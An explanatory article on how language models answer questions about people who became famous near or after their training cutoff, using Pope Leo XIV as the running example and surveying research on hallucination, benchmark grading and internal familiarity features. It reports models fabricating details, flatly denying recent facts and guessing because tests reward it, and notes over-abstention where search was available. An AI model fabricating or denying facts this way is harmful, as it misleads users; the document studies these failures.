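# How language models handle newly prominent people they know almost nothing about

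## What a model can do when asked about someone it barely knows

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous collection of text. Its developer stops adding to that collection some time before releasing the model, and people then use the model for months or years. Meanwhile, new popes, ministers and murder suspects enter the news, and users ask about them. A *newly prominent person* is someone whose public coverage rose sharply just before or after the model's training text ends, so their name appears rarely or never in that text even though the news is full of it when users ask.

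Robert Prevost is a convenient example because he had only the modest coverage of a senior churchman until a conclave elected him pope in 2025. The Chicago-born friar had led the Augustinian order for twelve years, served as bishop of Chiclayo in Peru, and taken over the Vatican department for bishops in 2023. The table shows the dates of his rise beside the dates that *The next generation of Claude Models* gives for the end of training data for three models from the developer Anthropic.

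| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Training data of Claude Haiku 3 end |
| 30 September 2023 | Pope Francis makes Prevost a cardinal |
| March 2025 | Training data of Claude Sonnet 4 end |
| 21 April 2025 | Francis dies |
| 8 May 2025 | The conclave elects Prevost, who takes the name Leo XIV |
| July 2025 | Training data of Claude Sonnet 4.5 end |

Claude Haiku 3 could have learned about the future Pope Leo XIV as a bishop in Peru who had recently moved to Rome. Claude Sonnet 4 could also have learned that he was a cardinal, and its training data may have included his name in articles guessing at the next pope. But the data contained no true account of a Leo XIV because he had not yet been elected. Anthropic released that model in May 2025, so its first users could ask about a papacy that its data didn't cover. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data include the election and the first weeks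 of reporting on it. It is less clear whether that was enough, since Anthropic describes the model's knowledge as "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025.

A model's release date is a poor guide to whether it knows about a newly prominent person. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Leo XIV's election (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025), but the model's specification page, OpenAI's *GPT-5*, gives its knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024, seven months before the conclave. National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI* says GPT-5 knows about Leo because it came out after his election, but if GPT-5 named the new pope correctly, it most likely used a web search.

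### Training, cutoffs and search

During training, a language model predicts what comes next in text, and software adjusts its billions of numerical parameters to improve the predictions. Further training on instructions and human preferences turns the model into an assistant. *Stored knowledge* is what the model can produce from those parameters alone, without search or supplied documents. It changes little between releases. As Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues explain in *LLMLagBench* (2025), developers seldom train a finished model on new text because doing so is often impractical and can damage what the model already does well.

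The *stated cutoff* is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The *effective cutoff* is the date after which a model's measured knowledge drops sharply, and it is often earlier. Pęzik and colleagues put the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 in December 2024, about three months before its training data ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" in a narrower sense that applies to one source at a time. In that sense, a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the date of the version whose wording the model predicts best. Anthropic's "reliable" date is the company's own estimate of something similar. The stated and effective cutoffs can coincide, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 as both dates for a newer model.

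Search can give a model information from after its training cutoff. The product around the model sends a query to a search engine and adds the text it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's question. *Grounding* means basing the answer only on those documents or on documents the user has supplied. A person or program must first make the *search decision*, the choice to look something up before answering, and search is not always available. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, web search is a separate tool that an organisation's administrator can disable, so the same model may be able to look up a new pope at one organisation but not at another.

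### Why coverage of the last months is thin

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. News reports covered Leo's election as pope on 8 May 2025. Profiles followed, then biographies, then a great many articles on other subjects that mention in passing that he is pope. Training data that end a year after July 2025 will therefore state the fact many more times, and in many more wordings, than data that end in that month, which contain only the earliest coverage.

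*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models recalled older events better than recent ones, with accuracy falling as the training cutoff approached. It suggested that this was likely because newer events are less represented in training data, but did not test the explanation. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They trained six open models further on web pages that a crawler had collected strictly after each model's cutoff. Five of the six also improved on news questions about events *before* the cutoff. The gain was small, averaging 0.027 across all six on a 0-to-1 score, but such training can cause forgetting, which would have lowered the score.

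Öncel and colleagues credit the gain mainly to repetition. About 60 to 70 per cent of the addresses in the later crawls were pages that earlier crawls had already visited. The experiment only partly supports the accumulation argument, because repeat visits to old pages are not quite the same as new articles about old events. It does show that models keep learning about a period from text gathered after it, and there is least of this later text for the newest events.

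A model can also train on many more outdated copies of a page than current ones. Cheng and colleagues showed this for Wikipedia articles. They found that new web crawls contain a good deal of old material, and that deduplication, which is meant to remove repeated documents, misses copies that differ slightly. If the same holds for news about people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on a few weeks of pages naming Leo as pope and twelve years of pages naming Francis.

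*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) suggests that models may do worse on recent news partly because more websites have restricted crawlers since ChatGPT appeared. For example, Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, removed *New York Times* articles from recent editions over copyright and stopped collecting them. Newly prominent people first appear on news sites, so losing those sites probably limits what a model knows about them more than what it knows about people with long encyclopedia entries.

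### The possible responses

Suppose a user asks Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2025, "Who is Robert Prevost, the new pope?" The answers below are made up for illustration.

| Response | Example | Search unavailable | Search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "An American cardinal, elected on 8 May 2025, now Leo XIV." | Right | Right |
| Fabrication | "A cardinal known for his 2019 book on migration." (There is no such book.) | Error | Error |
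| Outdated denial | "Prevost is not the pope. Francis is." | Error | Error |
| Namesake confusion | "A Canadian set designer who died in 1982." | Error | Error |
| Abstention | "My training data don't cover his election, so I can't tell you about it." | Right, if the model lacks the fact | Poor service |
| Search | The model looks up the name and answers from what it finds. | Impossible | Right, if the answer follows the pages |

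Three kinds of answer are errors whatever tools the model has. *Fabrication* is stating a specific claim about a person as fact without any basis for it. *Outdated denial* is insisting that a recent fact is false because it is absent from the training data. ChatGPT did this in October 2025 when it told a user that "Pope Leo XIV does not exist", as National Catholic Register reported. *Namesake confusion* is answering with facts about another person who has the same or a similar name. Several people have names like Prevost's, including an American philosopher born in the same year.

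*Abstention*, declining to answer or admitting ignorance, is harder to grade. It is the best a model can do when it lacks the fact and search is switched off. When search is available, abstaining still involves no false claim, but the user misses an answer that a single query would have supplied, and the mistake is the decision not to search. Whether a response counts as abstention or outdated denial also depends on its wording. "I have no record of that election" is a true statement about the model's data, while "There has been no election" is a claim about the world that the model has no basis for making.

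A model can also give a stale answer. Asked "Who is Robert Prevost?", it might reply that he is a cardinal who heads the Vatican's department for bishops. This reply doesn't invent or deny anything, and it was true in March 2025, but it was wrong by June. Adding "as of early 2025" would fix it, so it seems fair to count the undated version as an error and the dated one as a correct but partial answer.

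Developers already count declined answers separately from wrong ones when they test a model's stored knowledge. Anthropic (2026) reports asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects with no online lookup and marking each answer right, wrong or declined. The model gave more right answers than its predecessor and slightly more wrong ones, so it declined less often. A count of right answers alone would have missed the increase in wrong ones. For newly prominent people, though, "wrong" is too broad a label, because inventing a book title and saying that the pope does not exist cause users different problems, which may need different remedies.

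A single reply can also mix categories. National Catholic Register describes one that correctly reported Leo's election but invented a resignation for Francis. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which tests 14 models on nine tasks, splits each response into small claims and checks them one at a time. In tasks where the model works from a supplied text, it counts any claim the text does not support as an error, even if the claim is true. If the same rule were applied to search, a model that read three articles about Leo and added a true detail from its stored knowledge would give an answer that was correct but not fully grounded in the articles.

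### Newly prominent, obscure and invented people

Most research on what models do with unfamiliar names uses people who are permanently obscure or who do not exist. A model's stored knowledge of a newly prominent person is similarly limited, and the differences between the cases are outside the model. Anthropic's short tutorial *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* warns that a model's knowledge is thin on "anything rare, recent, or niche".

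A retired chemist with a staff page and two papers barely appears in a model's training data. The web has little more, and a search may turn up nothing useful or the wrong chemist. Few users would be surprised if the model answered "I don't know". For an invented person, there is nothing to find. Every specific biographical claim is false, which makes invented names very useful for testing, and "no such person exists" is a correct answer.

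The web held thousands of pages about Leo XIV within hours of his election. A single search would tell a model who he is, and users who have seen his name on front pages reasonably expect a chatbot to know something about him. Flatly denying that the person exists, which was correct for the invented person, is among the worst answers here. This is the main reason to be cautious about applying results from invented names to newly prominent people. A model could score perfectly on invented names by rejecting every name it does not recognise, but it would then also reject the names of real people who became famous after its training.

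In one *HALOGEN* task, Ravichander and colleagues asked models to describe famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. GPT-4 went along with essentially none of them. A model can use stored knowledge to reject this meeting as impossible, since Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. But if its training data end in March 2025, it can't use them to rule out that someone became pope in May. Good performance at rejecting impossible premises is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats premises that are merely new to it.

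Whether someone counts as newly prominent also depends on when a model's training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, by which time Leo had been pope for almost a year. For that model he is an ordinary famous person, and the difficulty now arises with people who rose to fame in the spring and summer of 2026. Newly prominent people also differ in how much was written about them before they became famous. Prevost had decades of record under his birth name and none as Leo XIV, so a model might do well with one name and badly with the other. Someone who becomes famous overnight as the suspect in a shooting may have no earlier record.

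### Where a wrong answer comes from

The responses above describe what the user sees, whereas Ravichander and colleagues classify errors by their probable origin in the training data. In a Type A error, the data contained the correct fact but the model still got it wrong. In a Type B error, the data contained the false claim, or a true one that the model took out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false claim, and the model invented an answer by over-generalising.

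Their case studies show how much the mix of error types varies with the subject. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the web text that the researchers searched, which makes these errors Type A. Made-up software packages were often Type B. Of 29 that Llama-3-70B invented, 21 appeared somewhere in that text, for instance as a file name in one programmer's project. For the stories about impossible meetings, the two people's names rarely appeared in the same document, so the data gave the stories hardly any support. Such a story was Type A or Type C depending on whether the data included the birth and death dates that rule the meeting out.

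The types can overlap. A collection may contain both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that place his birth in Kenya, so an error about his birthplace would be both Type A and Type B. "Francis is the pope", from Claude Sonnet 4.5, would probably also be both types, because its data cover the election as well as the twelve years before it. The same sentence from Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to classify, because every document that named Francis as pope was right when it was written, and the scheme has no type for facts that have expired. The closest is Type B, which includes claims taken out of context. Namesake confusion is also Type B, since the set designer's biography is true of the set designer. An invented quotation from Leo's first speech as pope would be Type C if it came from Claude Sonnet 4.

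Sorting real errors this way requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. When Ravichander and colleagues traced models' errors, they had the training data only for OLMo. For the Llama and GPT models, they searched public collections as substitutes. Finding a claim in the data also does not prove that it caused the error, and the data may imply a fact without stating it.

For newly prominent people, dates can sometimes rule out misremembering as the cause of a model's error, without anyone inspecting the training data. Claude Sonnet 4's stated training cutoff is March 2025, before Leo gave his first speech as pope, so if it gets the speech wrong without search, it can't be misremembering a report of it. This inference depends on the stated cutoff being accurate. Pęzik and colleagues caution that a model may take in knowledge at several stages of training, and a later stage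 could include text from after the stated cutoff.

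## Why training leads models to guess about rarely mentioned people

Some false statements that models make about people have no source in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning to predict text pushes a model towards plausible falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. The paper uses "hallucination" for any plausible false statement, which includes fabrication, outdated denial and namesake confusion.

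*Why Language Models Hallucinate* opens with the example of its lead author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. When asked for the date three times and told to answer only if it knew, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Judging statements and writing them

The first half of the argument concerns a *base model*, which hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. Proving that base models make errors takes some care, because a model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by repeating only true sentences from its training data.

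Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Take a woman called Ana whose birthday is missing from the training data. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The judging test presents a valid answer half the time and a random wrong one the other half. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every answer. If the probability is above 1/364, that counts as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". The theorem then links the two tasks:

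error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text. The calculation takes the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364 and compares their share of the model's output with their share of the training text.

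With no information about Ana, a well-calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the model's error rate on the test is 0.5. The formula then gives 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0, which means at least 99.4 per cent of the model's answers about Ana's birthday must be wrong. The actual figure is 364 in 365, or 99.7 per cent.

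The factor of 2 comes from the way the test mixes its examples. The model wrongly classifies a date as valid only if it gives that date a probability above 1/364. It therefore writes the date more than 1/364 of the time, but the date makes up only 1/728 of the test. The model can also make the opposite mistake and rate a true answer too low. If it is calibrated, it must give its low-rated answers as much total probability as they have in the training text. The few true answers among them are rated too low to account for all of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

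Training tends to make δ small. If a model's high-rated answers were too common or too rare in its output, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) show that a model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound because its δ is close to 1. Such a model never errs, but it predicts text very poorly.

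### Facts that appear exactly once

Researchers can estimate how much the facts missing from a training set matter, even though nobody can count them. If a birdwatcher has seen many species exactly once, there are probably many more she hasn't seen at all. Alan Turing turned this idea into a formula. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of observations so far that were of things seen only once.

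Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. They call the share of training examples whose fact appears only once the *singleton rate*, and prove that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least

singleton rate − 2 ÷ (number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

with 99 per cent probability, where N is the number of training examples. Suppose the data contain 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20. The two corrections are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong. The paper's own illustration rounds this to 20 per cent. The corrections matter for small collections: with 10,000 statements the last one alone is about 0.9, and the formula guarantees nothing.

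The singleton rate estimates how often questions will concern facts that the model has never seen, and most of the unavoidable errors are on those questions. The result does not imply that models get once-seen facts wrong, since a model might remember every one of them.

The bound first appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in a version that did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested it on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the collection, which made the model worse calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. This fits the theory, in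 which a model can make fewer errors if it is less well calibrated.

### A person with five articles

Suppose five articles in a model's training data mention a regional judge, who becomes justice minister a month after the data ends. The theorem is based on counts of facts, not people, so what it implies depends on the question asked about her.

| Question | Support in the training data | What the theorem suggests |
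|---|---|---|
| What was her job before politics? | Five articles | Little pressure to guess |
| Where did she study law? | One article | The model may remember, or may guess |
| What does she think about bail? | None | Strong pressure to guess |
| Who is the justice minister? | Hundreds of articles naming her predecessor | Nothing, because the answer has changed |

Several of the theorem's assumptions don't fit the judge well. It treats each answer as random and independent of every other, which is nearly true of birthdays but not of biographies. A judge almost certainly has a law degree, probably from a university in her own country, and her rulings give some indication of her opinions. A model can use such patterns, so its guesses about her will be right more often than its guesses about Ana's birthday, and its wrong guesses will be more believable.

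The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. This stops being true when the judge is appointed, because she appears in almost none of the text but many users suddenly ask about her, mostly about things the five articles don't cover. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when questions differ from the training data in this way, so the theorem probably underestimates the error rate for questions about her.

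A more serious mismatch is that facts in the theorem never change. The predecessor's name appears hundreds of times, so it contributes nothing to the singleton rate, yet the model will wrongly give it as the answer. The theory explains why a model might invent the new minister's views on bail, but not why it might deny that she is the minister.

Even for stable facts, the bound is only a minimum, and the actual error rate can be higher. Models are notorious for inventing book and article references, even though these usually appear many times online and so should be safe. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks may simply be worse than databases at storing titles (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, in *Nature*).

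### Why grading rewards a guess

Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess at Ana's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

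The *Nature* version compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on a leaderboard that counts right answers. But when Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini got 20.2 per cent. GPT-5-mini had lost points because it declined to answer, not because it had less knowledge.

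The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than t.

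When t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If the model is 60 per cent sure which university the judge attended, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. At 90 per cent, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, the model would do better to answer in both cases.

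Stating the rule doesn't guarantee that models follow it well. Kalai and colleagues tested it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

The rule also depends on the model's estimate of p, which is a problem when facts change. A model whose data end in March 2025 has good reason to be 99 per cent sure that Francis is pope. With t = 0.9 it should answer, but that answer would be wrong from the day Francis died. To decline at the right time, the model would have to become less confident as time passes, at least about facts such as who holds an office. Penalising errors would encourage this only if the test included facts that had changed since training.

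### Confident guesses about strangers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed guessing emerge during training. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, and generated biographies of them from sentence templates. They then trained a small, 44-million-parameter model from scratch on these biographies alone. The model first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its progress then stalled before it began to connect particular names with particular facts, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people to learn.

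During training, the researchers also tested the model on people who weren't in its training biographies. The best prediction for a stranger's employer gives each company a probability equal to the share of people who work there. The model came close to this at first, but once it started learning about individuals, it began to predict specific wrong values for strangers with too much confidence. This is worse than Ana's case in the theorem, where the model spreads its probability evenly over the dates. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had trained on, so its output contained some information about which people were in its training data.

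The experiment suggests that a model may fabricate details about someone who takes office after its cutoff as a side effect of learning about other politicians. A model that has learned to follow a politician's name with a party, a constituency and a career may do the same for a name it has never seen. The implications are less clear for people with a few mentions. When the researchers made some people much more common in the data than others, the model learned about the rarest ones most slowly. The researchers also suggest that the model may need several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the details belong to that person, so the judge's five articles may be too few.

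Training the finished model on the new minister might not fix this. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their model further on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly.

These results come from a model thousands of times smaller than a commercial one. It had no training as an assistant and never saw "I don't know" as a possible answer, so it could indicate uncertainty only by spreading probability across different answers. The strangers also never appeared in its training data, which makes them closer to invented people than to the judge. The experiment shows how overconfidence can arise, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a current chatbot.

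### Recognising a fact before producing it

"Who is the pope?" and "Is Leo XIV the pope?" test the same fact, but a model may answer only one of them correctly. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Each fact appeared in ten wordings. As training went on, they asked the models to produce each fact, confirm it, and reject a false alternative.

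All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could do far better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the facts but produce almost none of them itself. The gap usually closed with more training, though one small model kept it throughout. When the researchers switched the training to unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the old facts and more slowly lost the ability to verify them.

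A model whose data include only the first weeks of a new papacy could be in this gap. It might say yes when asked whether Leo XIV is pope but name Francis when asked who the pope is. Users who already know the answer would then get more accurate replies, and a test made up only of yes-or-no questions would overstate how much the model can tell users who don't.

Davidson and colleagues then replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. The models soon produced the new answer instead of the old one. But when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. The models had learned that the new answer was true from sentences that never stated that the old one was now false.

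If the same happened with a change of minister, the model would agree with whichever name the user suggested. Real appointments may be easier or harder to learn than the change in the experiment. News reports often say whom the new minister replaces, which gives the model the missing information. But real training data also contain years of articles naming the predecessor, whereas the experiment removed every trace of the old answer before continuing. A model trained on both old and new articles may not even switch to the new name.

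The researchers also tested commercial models on real facts that had received more or less coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted the correct score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. If asked separately about the right score and a wrong one, it would accept both about 10 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.12). Weekly music charts are more like a change of office, because one song replaces another in the same position. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

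GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, declined most requests to produce poorly covered facts but didn't decline when the researchers asked it to verify them. A model that sensibly declines to name a little-known justice minister might still answer with a firm yes or no when asked whether a particular person holds the post.

The results for basketball scores and chart positions may not apply to people. In the controlled experiments, the researchers added facts to models that had already finished their main training, using sentences that stated each fact plainly, which news articles often don't do. Davidson and colleagues therefore think their results understate the effects in real training, but they didn't test this at full scale.

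### Objections to the theory

The most obvious objection is that many models now admit ignorance. *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both recognised that they didn't know the answer to the birthday question. DeepSeek's default chat model still invented dates, but it stopped when the prompt explicitly offered "I don't know" as an answer. This was an informal check of one question, which had already been public for months in a widely discussed paper, but the DeepSeek result does show how much a small change in wording can matter.

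Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Their theorem implies that a model that rarely errs must be poorly calibrated, as measured by δ, and later training can make it so. They cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore describes a tendency that developers have to overcome, and it can't be used to predict how often a finished chatbot will invent facts about a new minister.

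The LessWrong post raises a harder problem for the grading half of the argument. Leading models now hallucinate much less than they used to, even as their benchmark scores have kept rising. If developers train models to do well on benchmarks, and benchmarks reward guessing, hallucination should have risen too. Developers evidently reward other things as well. GPT-5-mini left 63 per cent of questions unanswered, which would be hard to explain if OpenAI cared only about accuracy. It seems more reasonable to treat grading as one of several pressures, whose strength varies by developer and model.

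The post also suggests a cause that the theory leaves out. During later training, the people or other models that rate answers can mistake a plausible falsehood for a fact. The model then learns to invent details, even where the rating scheme penalises errors. This seems especially likely with little-known people, since a rater who has never heard of the judge can't tell a made-up law degree from a real one without looking it up.

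## How a name registers as familiar or unfamiliar inside a model

An assistant that sometimes admits ignorance has to distinguish names it has learned about from names it hasn't. Researchers have found internal activity that differs between the two, a *familiarity signal*, in several families of models, and altering it changed the models' answers. These experiments raise the worry that a newly prominent person's name, after appearing in five articles, might register as familiar enough to stop a model from declining to answer, even though the articles supplied few of the facts users ask for.

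### Reading and altering a model's activity

A language model learns its own strategies for picking answers during training instead of following rules its developers wrote. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that these strategies "arrive inscrutable" to the developers. Researchers therefore have to infer them from the numbers the model computes.

A model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. By the middle layers, the list for "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" carries information about the whole name.

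A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to these lists. They show the model many famous and invented names, record the numbers at the same point each time, and look for a weighting that separates the two groups. A common measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen famous name above a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A successful probe shows that the numbers contain information about whether a name is famous or invented, but not that the model uses this information.

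A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks each list into a few patterns, called *features*, from a large dictionary. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the dictionary has 32,768 features, and 50 of them represent each state of the model. Because so few are active at once, a single feature often matches something a person can name, such as a sport.

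*Steering* tests whether a feature affects the answer. Researchers add some amount of its pattern to the model's numbers while the model is working:

new activity = old activity + α × pattern

A larger α makes the feature stronger. If the answers change as predicted, and random patterns of the same size don't have the same effect, the feature probably influences what the model writes.

### Features for known and unknown names

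In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used these methods on Google's small open Gemma 2 models and on Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

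For each feature, they then subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. Some features separated the groups well for all four kinds of entity, and the best ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, "LeBron James" activated one feature and the made-up player "Wilson Brown" activated another. Small changes, as in "Michael Joordan" or the film title "20 Angry Men", were enough to make a name register as unknown. To check whether the features were merely reacting to improbable words, the researchers compared the features' activity with how predictable each word was and found almost no correlation.

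Steering was much better at making the models decline questions than at making them answer. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it declined nearly every question. When they removed the model's ability to use that feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced declining only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama, though it made Gemma invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were generally weaker in the larger models.

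The features also affected recall. Certain parts of the model retrieve facts by attending to the name, and they did this less when the name registered as unknown. If a new minister's name looks unfamiliar, the model may therefore decline to answer questions about them, and it may also fail to retrieve the few facts it did learn.

These interventions were very strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity in those layers, and the results can be messy. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, though it had no correct facts about him. With the "unknown" feature at a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player. The experiment shows that the feature can make the model decline to answer, but it is weaker evidence of how often the feature does so in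 ordinary use.

### Declining by default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how features activate and suppress one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, beginning with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. The model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball," but when answering a user's question as an assistant, it said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format seems to activate, whatever the user asks. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that respond to known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model says "Basketball". On this account, the model declines by default and answers when something familiar overrides that default.

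Steering mostly supported this. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism seems to explain an error that arose without steering. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Karpathy's name had apparently turned off the model's default of declining, even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined. It also declined, without any steering, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less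 well-known researcher.

This detailed account covers a few prompts in one model, and it has gaps. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

A model can also recognize a name it has false information about. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that steering still works on this wrong fact. The feature that registers the tower as known evidently doesn't depend on the model having the right city.

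It is less clear whether models have a separate internal sign that an answer is wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* identified a feature that produces the opening word of refusals, but found no equivalent for wrong answers. The features most associated with errors reflected the topic, phrasing and format. Ferrando and colleagues did find a feature in an older Gemma model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but low enough that the feature would miss many errors. It responded to text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

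### Degrees of familiarity

Language models seem to recognise names much more easily than they learn facts about the people who have them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In all four, internal activity separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95. But when Brzezinka asked each model five times about each of 42 famous athletes, the smallest model was not right all five times for any athlete, and the larger models were for only 2, 10 and 19.

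The grading was strict and sometimes penalised answers only for exceeding the length limit. A more lenient standard raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. In many of the errors, a model identified the person correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. A model may similarly name a new minister's party correctly but add a false career.

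In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether familiarity comes in degrees. The dataset contained 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, divided into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, along with 240 invented names. Probes could separate real names from invented ones in all four model families tested. In the two families adapted to Polish, Bielik and PLLuM, familiarity also rose with popularity. Their average rank correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.57, where 1 would mean that familiarity and popularity ranked the names identically. In the multilingual families, Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11.

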